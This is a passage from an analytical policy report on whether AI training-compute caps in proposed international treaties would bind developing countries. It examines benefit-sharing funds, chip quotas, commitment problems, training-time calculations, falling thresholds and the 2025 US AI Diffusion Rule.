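Such a country would still be three tiers below the frontier. The fund would help it adopt and adapt AI, but would do little to satisfy critics who want developing states to train their own large models. Grants could depend on milestones, such as training a certain number of specialists, but the report does not link them to a limit on AI training. Treaty negotiators would have to add that link, and the G77 would probably resist, since it already asks for this help and would now have to give its support in return.

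The United Nations (2026) reported that Guterres gave the $3 billion figure at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and described it as less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. In July he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. In late November WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, still described the fund as his proposal. There is no public record of a government or company pledging money to the fund.

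The fund is tiny compared with private investment. Tom's Hardware, using figures that the Financial Times compiled after first-quarter results, put the 2026 investment plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion. The fund would equal 0.4 per cent of that. The comparison is rough, because some of the $725 billion pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services. But the $725 billion covers only one year, and the fund would have to last for several.

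The UN counts 92 states as least developed, landlocked developing or small island developing countries, and most recipients would come from these groups. If $3 billion were split equally among them, each would get about $33 million. A country that spent a fifth of this on chips, at the World Bank's figure of $30,000 to $40,000 each, could buy roughly 160 to 220. That would be enough to adapt existing models and run them for a ministry or a few universities, but far too few to train a frontier model. Osinbajo and Tsado think Africa could build useful infrastructure for tens of millions of dollars, so they might still consider the money well spent.

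The United Nations report warns that some promises on AI finance have no clear source of funding. In early 2025, for instance, an African summit resolved to create a $60 billion fund. Even if that money arrived and reached every African state, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still receive nothing from the announced schemes.

Technology companies could fill the new fund by donating between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. At the higher rate, raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion of transactions. The report's proposal was inspired by a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But passengers in France, which introduced the charge, have to pay it, while technology companies could decline to donate.

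A similar appeal has already drawn little support. At the COP31 climate talks in November 2026, Türkiye launched a voluntary pledge that mainly concerned cleaner energy for AI but also included a call for better access for developing countries. Only nine states and one large technology company, Alibaba, signed at the launch, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). The energy provisions may have deterred some companies, but the response is still a poor sign for a fund that would rely on companies' generosity.

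### Shared chips and training places

Governments could also offer computing power directly. Participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed shared regional pools of chips, and India has promised to make 38,000 chips available at subsidised prices. Gill and Dhar argue in *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure* that chips in Hyderabad do little for a researcher in Accra without rules on who may use them, when, and what happens to the data. They point to the computing grid for CERN's physics experiments as a model. It links 170 centres in 42 countries and serves more than 12,000 scientists.

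A regional pool would cost each member less than its own data centre, but the host government could still cut off its neighbours. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public compute facilities with an explicit mandate to serve developing countries, open criteria for access and independent review. It also recommends making workloads portable, so that users can move them elsewhere. That would weaken any threat to withdraw access, provided another facility had room.

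"CERN for AI" can mean two different things. The civil-society coalitions that used the name in July 2026 want a network of research centres around a central hub, CADE reports. Sastry and colleagues discuss a large joint cluster whose members would share the cost of training frontier models, and perhaps of making chips. They think putting much of frontier development in one institution might make it easier to secure. A clinic in Lesotho would gain directly from the network, but would gain from the joint cluster only if the institution released its models on affordable terms.

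CERN is an awkward precedent for poorer states. Its full members contribute according to national income and vote in its council. India, Pakistan and Brazil are associate members, which pay less and have no vote. An AI laboratory with the same arrangement might admit scientists from developing countries without giving their governments control over it.

China's offer is mostly training. In *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu (2026) told a group of states interested in capacity-building that three workshops in China had brought together nearly 200 of their representatives over two years. In July, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on courses and seminars over five years. Divided among the G77's more than 130 members, that would be seven or eight people per country each year. These trainees could make a real difference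 to a small regulator, but their countries would still be short of chips.

The United Arab Emirates has offered more money, announcing a $1 billion initiative for AI projects in Africa in November 2025. A year later an official said that just over 10 per cent was being deployed, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). The official's export-finance office can lend to governments that buy Emirati products and services. With such loans, African countries would get data centres and software sooner but would owe money to the state whose companies supplied them.

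Neither China nor the Emirates has asked recipients to support a training limit in return. A state that can get courses from China and loans from the Emirates without supporting a limit therefore has less reason to sign a treaty to get similar help.

### Benefits in treaty drafts and research papers

The published treaty proposals are far more precise about limits than about benefits. In the draft by Miotti and Akash Wasil, Article VII commits each member to collaborate in good faith on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. It specifies no amount, recipient or date, so a government could comply by attending meetings. The draft does impose concrete duties to address danger, such as the next article's requirement that members set up an international hotline.

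The same draft starts its cap at 10²¹ FLOP. On the assumptions used earlier, 200 H100 chips, about as many as a poor country might buy with its share of the UN fund, could do that much computation in three and a half hours. A country could therefore receive the chips as its reward for joining and be forbidden to use them for a modest training run, though it could still run and lightly adapt existing models.

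*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes giving member countries a share in a joint institution that would develop the most advanced systems. States without a frontier developer could influence its work, and a mechanism would distribute the gains fairly among participating countries, though the proposal does not specify how. The institution is also meant to choose researchers for their expertise while representing many countries, aims that may conflict as long as most experienced researchers work for American and Chinese companies.

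*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) is more practical about delivery, describing a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that could acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people whom private companies serve badly. The Collaborative would pool money from governments and aid programmes, obtain technology from frontier laboratories and work with local businesses and charities. The paper's example is Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. Gavi's task is easier in one respect, because a vaccine dose keeps working without the manufacturer once it is given, whereas a hospital using a model over the internet needs the supplier every day.

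*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes development funds and controlled transfers of compute, algorithms and data. The transfer proposal draws on the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement on intellectual property. TRIPS requires rich members to encourage their companies to transfer technology to the least developed countries, but sets no amount. Those countries have complained for years that much of what rich governments report under this duty is ordinary aid.

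Several proposals use benefits to recruit members. Scholefield and colleagues list shared research, the distribution of AI resources and restrictions on trade with states that do not meet the standards as incentives. The trade restrictions could work without new money, since a country would join to keep the trade it already had. Their paper also cites a suggestion that leading states might share AI to increase their own market share. That would give those states a selfish reason to keep sharing, although critics of dependency would see it as confirming their fears. The treaty the paper recommends has no provision for sharing benefits, perhaps because it names only the United States and China as states that must join for it to be effective.

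People also disagree about why anyone should share the gains from AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* distinguishes a moral argument from a deal. The moral argument is that everybody bears some of the risk from AI and so should share in the gains, whatever they can offer. A deal requires something in return. Under the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 agreement on biodiversity, for example, countries get a share of the profits from their plants and other genetic resources. States far from the frontier have no such resource to withhold in AI, except perhaps minerals, data and their cooperation in enforcement. The moral argument would cover Malawi even if it had nothing to trade, but it would give donors fewer reasons to pay on time than a deal would.

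The same paper describes a US-led partnership in which participating states could buy or receive state-of-the-art chips after the project had used them to train a frontier model. These chips would be useful but always a generation behind. The states might also want copies of the model itself, and each copy held in another country would give spies another chance to steal it. The safety case for a limit therefore conflicts with sharing the model, which is the most valuable kind of access.

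### The commitment problem

A state that signs gives its support at once, and the rules on training and inspection start to apply, but the chips, money or model access arrive over the following years. By then the supplier has the signature it wanted, and a new government there may prefer to spend the money at home. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from a promise, but one will later have a reason to break it, and the other knows this in advance. James Fearon made the idea prominent in a 1995 article on why states sometimes fight wars that leave both worse off than a settlement would.

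An example with invented figures shows how much reliability matters. Suppose registering chips and hosting inspectors costs a country $2 million a year for ten years, and in return it should receive compute worth $10 million a year from the third year through the tenth. If every delivery arrives, the country receives $80 million worth of compute for $20 million. If instead there is a one-in-three chance each year, starting with the first delivery, that the supplier stops for good, the expected benefit falls to about $19 million. That is slightly less than the $20 million cost, even before counting any loss from the training limit itself.

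A country that accepted compute limits in exchange for access could threaten to leave the treaty if its supplier cut it off. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice, and a state with an advanced nuclear industry could make the other members nervous by giving notice. But a state that had depended on foreign compute would have nothing to train a frontier model with once the supply ended. It could stop cooperating with inspectors, but it might then lose the few chips it still had.

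Suppliers may also have good reasons to cut off access. A recipient might let a foreign company use its chips for a forbidden training run, just as India used a civilian reactor for a weapon. Any workable treaty would have to allow suspension for such a breach, so the recipient would worry about who decides whether one has occurred. The US Commerce Department's brief ban on foreign users of two frontier models in 2026 showed that a supplier acting alone can cut off access very quickly.

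Many of the promised goods also belong to companies that would not be parties to the treaty. The US government could promise Kenya compute from an American cloud provider, but would then have to buy it or require the company to supply it. If the promise relied on voluntary discounts, nobody would owe Kenya anything when the discounts ended.

### Payment first, conditional duties and guaranteed quotas

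The most direct remedy is to pay before the duties begin. The United Nations report describes doing this with bonds, based on a scheme that finances Gavi. Donor governments make legally binding pledges over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds against them so that investors' money goes to vaccination programmes immediately. The donors' payments later repay the bondholders. The scheme nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years.

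With similar bonds for AI, a country could have its data centre running before it accepted the first inspection. A later donor government could abandon its pledge only by breaking a binding commitment. But early payment moves the risk to the donors, because the recipient might take the money and neglect its duties. Paying in stages, with a grant before each new duty, would limit what either side could lose. The hardware would also need replacing within a few years, so a single payment at the start could not secure access for the life of the treaty.

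Debt relief is another kind of early payment. The UN report suggests cancelling part of a country's debt if it invests an equal amount in AI capacity. A creditor that has cancelled a loan can't easily reinstate it. But the country's total spending would not fall, because it would spend the money it had owed abroad on computing centres instead. This arrangement is useful only if the country could have repaid the debt.

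Conditional duties would keep the same timing but make each side's obligations depend on the other's. If the promised compute did not arrive, the recipient's duties would lapse, much as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals links developing countries' compliance to financial help. Supporters of a cap on dangerous training would find this hard to accept. They would not want a missed delivery to make a forbidden training run legal, especially if a foreign developer was waiting to take advantage.

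A safer version would suspend only the administrative duties, such as fees and routine reports, and keep the cap in force. Negotiators could also place the condition on the leading states. Under a licensing treaty, developers in those states would receive no new licence for a large training run until their governments had delivered the year's compute to poorer members. A delay would hurt the companies that had the chips, which would give them a strong reason to lobby for delivery, but also a reason to oppose the treaty's adoption.

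A guaranteed quota would fix the amount of access. The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted in 2025, contains a precedent. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the organisation, at least half of that as donations. The quota depends on an annex on how to deliver it, which governments left for later negotiation.

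An AI quota set as a share of new capacity would grow with the industry, while a fixed number of chips would lose value every time a faster chip appeared. One per cent of the $725 billion that the four companies planned to invest in 2026 would be $7.25 billion a year, more than twice the UN fund. The chip registry used to enforce a compute threshold could also be used to check whether the promised quota had reached its recipients.

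A country with a quota still depends on a supplier to deliver it. The IAEA partly addresses this problem for nuclear power by owning a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose supply fails for political reasons. An international body could own a similar reserve of AI compute, perhaps spread over several countries so that no single host could close it. Unlike uranium, which keeps for decades, AI chips are out of date within a few years, so the reserve would constantly need new money. If that money came from voluntary contributions, the reserve would have the same weakness as the IAEA's technical cooperation.

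Published model weights are much harder to take back. Once a hospital network in Ghana has downloaded an open-weight model, it can keep using it whatever happens to the treaty, as long as it has machines to run it on. A treaty could protect the right to publish models below the threshold and commit members to fund new models in languages that companies neglect.

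## Whether a threshold would bind states far from the frontier

In a bargain over access, a state gives up more the sooner its own developers could reach the threshold. A state whose developers would need decades loses almost nothing by accepting it, while one whose developers would need a month is promising not to do something it can already do.

Whether a threshold would bind states far from the frontier depends on the proposal, because the proposed thresholds differ widely. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would restrict hardly anyone outside the United States and China for years. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would already have stopped a developer in one G77 country. One draft's chip registration rules apply to any organisation with three servers in the same building.

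### Training time on small clusters

On the assumptions used earlier, an H100 chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. The time a cluster would need to reach a threshold is the threshold divided by the cluster's combined speed. A server with eight H100s delivers 3.2 × 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second, so it would reach 10²¹ FLOP in 312,500 seconds, or 3.6 days.

| H100 chips | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
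|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.6 days | 36 days | 9.9 years | 990 years |
| 200 | 3.5 hours | 35 hours | 145 days | 40 years |
| 1,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 50,000 | 50 seconds | 8 minutes | 14 hours | 58 days |

A poor country could buy about 200 chips with a fifth of an equal share of the UN's proposed fund, or about 1,000 with the whole share.

These times assume that the whole cluster works on one model without interruption. A national computing centre has many users, and if it gave one project a tenth of its 1,000 chips, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take more than nine months. Power cuts and inexperienced engineers would delay it further.

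A developer can also rent chips abroad. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.7 million at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour. A well-funded company in Nairobi or Dhaka could pay that. At the same price, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $174 million.

Some developers outside the leading countries have already trained models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. In 2023, a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters (the model's internal values) and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens (word fragments). *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a common approximation in which training compute is six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. By this formula, training Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A worldwide ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore have made the model illegal,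 although the United Arab Emirates was well behind the frontier at the time.

### The 2023 compute-cap draft

Under Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, members would regulate AI systems above 10²¹ FLOP and prohibit them above 10²⁴. A country with 200 chips could lawfully pass the lower threshold in an afternoon, as long as its developers followed the regulations.

Those regulations could still be a burden. The draft's examples include information security requirements, risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits. By the formula above, 10²¹ FLOP is enough to train a one-billion-parameter model, which is small today, on about 170 billion tokens. The run would cost about $1,700 on rented chips, so a university might pay more for the audit than for the training.

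The draft also covers organisations that never train anything. Above the upper threshold, it prohibits the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems. GPT-4 is well above that threshold, so the schools in Benin City could not lawfully have used it as a tutor. Between the two thresholds, anyone who uses a system must show that they follow appropriate safeguards. Most current chatbots are above the lower threshold of 10²¹, so this duty could reach clinics and small businesses. For a country far from the frontier, these provisions on use would matter much more than the ban on training. Negotiators could remove them by deleting a few words and still keep the cap.

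The draft also defines a FLOP too narrowly, as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster, so a literal reading would leave out most of the work in a modern training run. The drafters presumably did not intend this, and a final treaty would need a wider definition.

### The 2025 draft from MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a US non-profit organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Its Technical Governance Team wrote a much more detailed draft, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It contains four numerical limits:

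- **10²⁴ FLOP:** members prohibit any new training run above this level.
- **10²³ FLOP:** members prohibit further training above this level on models that existed before the agreement.
- **10²² FLOP:** developers must report larger runs in advance and wait for approval.
- **16 H100s:** members must register any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than this and open it to inspection.

Under this draft, training below 10²² FLOP would need no approval, and an international technical body could make exceptions for fields such as medicine. People could keep using existing models, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so the Benin City tutor would be legal.

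Scher and colleagues chose the hardware limit to fit the training limits. They calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴. This assumes that the chips run at half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Under the slower assumptions in the table above, the same chips would need 18 days and five years. Either way, somebody with 16 unregistered chips could pass the reporting threshold within weeks, but reaching the prohibited level would be impractical.

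The approval procedure would probably cause more political trouble than the ban. Before a run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to show the technical body all its training code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would then visit the site, and either country could refuse permission. A ministry in Nairobi with 200 chips could finish such a run in a day and a half, but it would first need permission from both governments.

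These rules would often not apply to adapting an open-weight model. Further training of a model with 70 billion parameters reaches the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP after about 24 billion tokens and the prohibited level of 10²³ after about 240 billion. Few African languages are likely to have 24 billion tokens of text online, so adapting such a model to one of them would usually need no approval. A regional project that covered dozens of languages, or added text generated by other models, might need it.

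Registration would affect more institutions. Two eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at the limit of 16 H100s and exempt, but a third in the same building would bring all 24 chips under the rules. Nvidia's newer B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so a single eight-chip B200 server would exceed the limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which is a lot for an individual but not for a national research centre.

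Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would also have to give two weeks' notice and get permission before moving any AI chips. A university with a small cluster might have to send it to a larger inspected facility and use it remotely, which would be inconvenient where internet connections are poor.

The United States and China would initially pay the international body's regular budget, so Malawi would pay only for its own officials. A country that wanted computing power would be worse off outside the agreement because, under the draft, members would deny non-members AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if unsupervised.

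### A threshold that falls as algorithms improve

The table shows what states could do on the day they signed. Both drafts account for better algorithms, and Miotti and Wasil expect members to lower their thresholds for that reason.

Suppose a treaty starts with a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and its members want to keep the same capability out of reach. If the compute needed for that capability falls threefold each year, the threshold after *t* years has to be 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ, or about 4 × 10²³ FLOP after five years. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would have needed nearly eight years to reach the original threshold, but would reach the new one in 12 days.

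When the treaty took effect, developers in the country that owned the cluster could legally have trained a model with 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Five years later, the same run would be more than twice the limit. The government might have accepted the treaty because the restriction seemed irrelevant, and later found that it applied to the largest project its researchers could afford.

A fixed threshold would also become easier to reach, but more slowly. If a given budget bought 30 per cent more computing power each year, roughly the historical pace, the money that buys 1,000 H100s today would buy 3.7 times as much capacity in five years. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take about two years, and the threshold would still be out of reach for most of these states.

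Registration has the same problem. Scher and colleagues point out that the minimum size of cluster inspectors monitor would have to fall by two-thirds each year to maintain the same protection. A limit of 16 H100s would become about five after one year and less than one after three. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

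The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes general AI models more capable for the same compute. If the restriction worked, the compute thresholds could stay near their original levels. But a researcher in Accra who designed a better training method on a laptop might break the agreement while using far less compute than the thresholds allow. The draft aims to keep the restriction narrow, and Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research.

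### How quickly the compute requirement falls

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Most newer estimates are higher, and they vary enormously.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, *C*, for each model. It assumes that *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is training compute, *k* measures how much the score rises with compute, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes within the same family gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of about six each year (*e* to the power 0.297 ÷ 0.168).

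The result depends heavily on *k*, which Ho and colleagues could estimate from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Two families imply a four- or fivefold fall each year, and the third implies a twentyfold fall. Allowing for statistical error, Ho and colleagues give a range from no fall to a fiftyfold fall.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay in an Epoch AI newsletter, finds published estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of anywhere from about 1.1 to 300 a year. Its author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), whose estimates are at the high end, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given score with the least compute so far. The compute needed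 fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the author combined the results. The author expected a fall of about twentyfold in the following year, with a range from two to 200.

Over five years, these differences change the answer completely:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Threshold after five years, from 10²⁶ FLOP | Time on 1,000 H100s | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 6 × 10²⁵ | 4.9 years | over 600 years |
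| 3 times | 4 × 10²³ | 12 days | 4 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10²² | 9 hours | 7 weeks |
| 10 times | 10²¹ | 42 minutes | 3.6 days |
| 20 times | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 78 seconds | 3 hours |

The last row is hard to believe because it would mean matching one of today's largest models with far less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. High rates measured over two years may not last for five, particularly if a cap limits the larger models whose output helps train small ones.

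Forecasts over shorter periods are more reliable. If a threshold that tracked capability started at 10²⁶ FLOP and halved each year, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than seven years. 1,000 chips can perform that much computation in a month. If the threshold fell threefold each year, it would reach that level in just over four years, and if it fell tenfold, in two. Unless the true rate is near the bottom of the published range, such a threshold would probably affect some states far from the frontier within a decade.

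Small developers may also benefit less from better algorithms than these estimates suggest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small language models with individual improvements removed. Earlier work had put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year. They attribute most of the difference to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, whose advantage over the previous design grows with the amount of compute.

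If efficiency improves more slowly at smaller scales, a threshold that fell at the rate seen in the largest models could fall too fast for states far from the frontier. It would prohibit training runs in Kenya or Bangladesh that were still too inefficient to produce the capability the treaty was meant to prevent. But Epoch AI's essay notes that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP and that the conclusions for 10²³ FLOP are extrapolated. The extrapolated gain at 10²³ FLOP is 2.23 times a year, not far below the threefold rate. Regulators would need new tests at the scale of the threshold before each reduction.

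### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

A training threshold is the same number of FLOP for every country. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 instead capped the quantity of AI chips that could be exported to most countries.

The rule divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips without limit, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). None of them belongs to the G77. The bottom tier contained 25 embargoed destinations, including China, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Everyone else was in the middle tier. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts about 120 countries with caps.

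A country in the middle tier could import up to the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs. Its government could raise this cap to 100,000 by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security. Orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. A local company that met US security standards could also apply to buy up to 320,000 over two years. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, explains that the company's allocation was separate from the country's.

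For most states far from the frontier, the cap was too high to matter. Fifty thousand H100s would have cost about $1.6 billion, more than a tenth of Malawi's annual output, and a Malawian university's order would have been well within the exemption. Even one order of 1,700 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 17 days. A single cluster of all 50,000 could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in two months, or repeat a run the size of Grok 4's in less than ten months. In this respect, the rule left the middle tier more freedom than either treaty draft.

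The cap mattered more to countries with large plans. India's 38,000 subsidised chips would have used up about three quarters of its cap if they had all counted towards it. Private data centres would have had to share what was left or qualify for separate treatment. The Bureau measured the allocations in processing power, so faster chips would have used them up sooner. About 22,000 B200s have the same capacity as 50,000 H100s.

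The rule was openly strategic. Certain trusted companies from the United States and its close allies could put up to 7 per cent of their worldwide AI computing capacity in any one middle-tier country. The White House said this would help them expand abroad while "keeping frontier training at home". The critics' charge that limits would keep latecomers dependent applies much more to this rule than to a cap that also binds companies in California equally.

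Some of the best-known objections came from Europe, because the rule put some EU members, such as France, in the top tier and others, such as Poland, in the middle tier. On the day of the announcement, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned and argued that the United States would benefit if the whole EU could buy American chips without limits. Poland was unlikely to need 50,000 advanced chips immediately. Its complaint, like India's objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, was partly about being given a lower status than other states.

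The Trump administration later made a similar criticism. On 13 May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The bureau said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Critics had also warned that foreign competitors would take the customers US companies had to turn away, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*.

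The Bureau told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. In the meantime it issued three guidance documents, listed in Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), on the use of exported chips to train AI models, the diversion of chips to forbidden buyers, and China's own advanced chips. In the last of these, the Bureau warned that using certain Chinese chips could breach US export rules, so a country that disliked American conditions could not safely assume it could buy from Huawei instead. Older export controls also remained in force, including licence requirements for some G77 members such as the Emirates.

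Washington then began to promote sales. The White House's July 2025 executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, aimed to have the world adopt American AI technologies, standards and governance models. In October the Commerce Department launched a programme to support "full-stack" packages, which combine products such as chips, models and applications, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. CyberScoop reported that the department later asked companies for proposals so it could offer "allies and partners" a menu of these packages.

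A package has no national chip cap, but it could tie a buyer to American suppliers for models and software as well as hardware.

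## Whether a limit would widen or narrow the gap

The United States can tie foreign buyers to American chips and models without any treaty, and its developers can train larger models every year. Most states would therefore be behind with or without a compute limit. To judge a limit, they have to compare the gap under it with the gap under an unlimited race. A treaty could leave them far from equal but still closer to the frontier than they would be in that race.

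### A toy comparison

The figures in this example are illustrative. A leading developer's largest training run uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known run. A latecomer's largest run uses 10²⁴. The leader's runs grow fivefold a year and the latecomer's threefold. The treaty caps new runs worldwide at 10²⁶ FLOP from its first day.

| Year | Leader without a cap (FLOP) | Latecomer (FLOP) | Ratio without a cap | Ratio of new runs with a cap |
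|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ | 500 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 830 | 33 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1,400 | 11 |
| 3 | 6.3 × 10²⁸ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2,300 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 3.1 × 10²⁹ | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,900 | 1.2 |

Without the cap, the ratio of the leader's compute to the latecomer's after *t* years is 500 × (5/3)ᵗ, so it grows by two thirds every year. With the cap, the ratio is 100 ÷ 3ᵗ, and the latecomer reaches the cap after 4.2 years.

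Until the fifth year, the latecomer's own runs are the same size with or without the cap. The gap narrows only because the cap holds the leader back. A government that cares only about what its own developers can do therefore gains nothing from the cap, and starts to lose in the fifth year. The cap helps a government that worries about its relative position, for example because its companies compete with the leader's or because it fears the leader's power.

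### How realistic the growth rates are

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year, faster than the 30 per cent assumed earlier. Multiplying the growth in costs by the growth in performance per dollar gives roughly the fivefold growth in compute.

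At the same rate of improvement in chips, a latecomer would have to double its spending every year to triple its compute every year. If rental prices fell as fast as chip costs, a training run at the limit would cost about $33 million after 4.2 years, which a rich company or a middle-income government could afford.

The latecomer's starting point is also plausible for some states, though Malawi would start much further back. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) examines whether Brazil and Mexico could train a 671-billion-parameter model comparable to DeepSeek's on 10 trillion tokens. It compares H100 chips with older A100s, and a 90-day run with a 150-day one, and finds the project technically and economically viable. DeepSeek's model uses only 37 billion of its parameters on each token, so by the formula given earlier the run would take about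 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On the earlier assumptions about chip speed, that would require about 700 H100s for 90 days or 430 for 150 days. Such a country can therefore use a smaller cluster if it accepts a slower run.

The leader's growth rate is less secure. At the rental price used earlier, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $870 million. If that cost rose 3.5-fold a year, one run would cost $130 billion after four years. Longer runs have also contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027.

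The supply of chips may slow the leaders too. The top laboratories have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once they have most of the chips, as Epoch AI points out, their growth will depend on total production, and AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the leader's runs grew at that rate and the latecomer's still tripled each year, the ratio between them would fall from 500 to about 240 in four years without any treaty. But a chip shortage would probably slow the latecomer too, because the largest customers can outbid it.

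An unlimited race therefore widens the gap only if the leaders keep growing faster than everyone else. A cap at 10²⁶ FLOP would narrow the gap in training compute much further, whether or not they do.

### Chips, existing models and running costs

The toy example assumes that the latecomer can buy what it needs. If its budget never grew and only its chips improved, it would take more than eleven years to reach the limit. If suppliers refused to sell to it, it would stay at 10²⁴ FLOP. The ratio would then settle at 100 to one, which is smaller than in the race, but it would be a poor measure of success because neither side would be growing.

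The leader would keep an advantage even after the other developer reached the line. The largest known data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. On the earlier assumptions, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in just under two days, which allows about 190 runs a year. A country with 1,000 H100s would need nearly eight years for one. According to a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, final training runs account for a minority of what developers spend on research compute. A cap on the size of each run would still let the leader test far more designs, so its models at the line would probably be better.

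The leader may also keep the model it trained at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the treaty. How long this advantage lasts depends on how members revise the threshold. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, if the threshold stayed fixed, better algorithms would make up for a fivefold difference in compute in about eleven months. Members could instead lower the threshold to keep the same capability out of reach. This would be the safest version of the rule, but it would also protect the incumbents' best product from competition, because no new model could lawfully match it.

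Customers abroad would also be more exposed to losing access. When the US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, as *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts. Customers in that position today can wait for a competitor to catch up, but a falling threshold might prevent any competitor from doing so.

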